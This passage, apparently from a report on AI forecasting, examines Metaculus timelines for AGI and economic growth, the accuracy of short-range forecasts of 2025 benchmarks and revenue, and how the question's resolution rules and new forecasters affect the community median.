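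Forecasts of when world output will jump differ even within Metaculus. In February 2026, according to a copy saved by Longterm Wiki, 66 forecasters expected a 25% jump about four years after AGI. Adding four years to the March 2026 median for general AI gives roughly 2036. A different group of 114 put the first 30% jump in October 2059. Medians don't add up exactly, and 30% is a higher bar, but those two differences are unlikely to explain a 23-year gap. The two groups probably disagree about what AI will do to the economy.

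Short-range forecasts provide some check on people who expect transformative AI early. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mostly through the AI Digest newsletter and social media, predicted AI progress during 2025. Like a Metaculus sample, the respondents were self-selected, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
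|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were good. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting point. But even tripling the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion. Forecasters also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did.

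People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well at one-year forecasts as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive, because they differ on how much the scores mean. A good record over one year is therefore weak evidence for a date of either 2030 or 2050.

Over a slightly longer period, forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions from superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Most forecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers gave a median of about 2054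 for AI solving a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. These results weaken the case for moving the Metaculus date towards the experts' 2050. Self-selection may have made the Metaculus forecasters more accurate.

The Metaculus crowd's forecast for weakly general AI has so far looked too early. Its 2023 median was January 2026, which passed without the question resolving. A median should be too early half the time, so the miss is not a serious failure, but the question's tests are probably part of the reason. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the conversation test was the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which someone actively tries to make the AI fail. Somebody also has to organise such a test, and companies have little commercial reason to train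 a general model on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The forecast date therefore depends partly on whether forecasters expect anyone to attempt these tests.

Metaculus can also annul a question when events overturn an assumption behind it, and then nobody receives a score. It did this in January 2025 to a question about a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (Metaculus, 2024), on which forecasters had given a 90% chance. The general-AI question is at greater risk of a similar outcome because it may stay open for years, with resolution scheduled for December 2199. Until it resolves, forecasters face no penalty for carelessness, and users who never return still count toward the community forecast, with less and less weight.

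New forecasters can therefore move the median even if nobody revises an estimate. The general-AI question had 1,437 forecasters in the December 2024 copy, 1,499 in February 2025 and 1,741 that August. The 62 who joined between December and February are too few to explain the 21-month drop unless recent forecasts were weighted very heavily, so many existing forecasters probably revised their estimates. The 242 who joined between February and August could have had a larger effect on the move back.

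Those users can also read everything described in the earlier sections. If someone enters 2030 because the AI Futures Project has just moved its forecast earlier, the median moves towards that forecast without any new evidence. Metaculus cannot separate such entries from independent ones, so when its date and a published model's date move together, the agreement adds little support to either.
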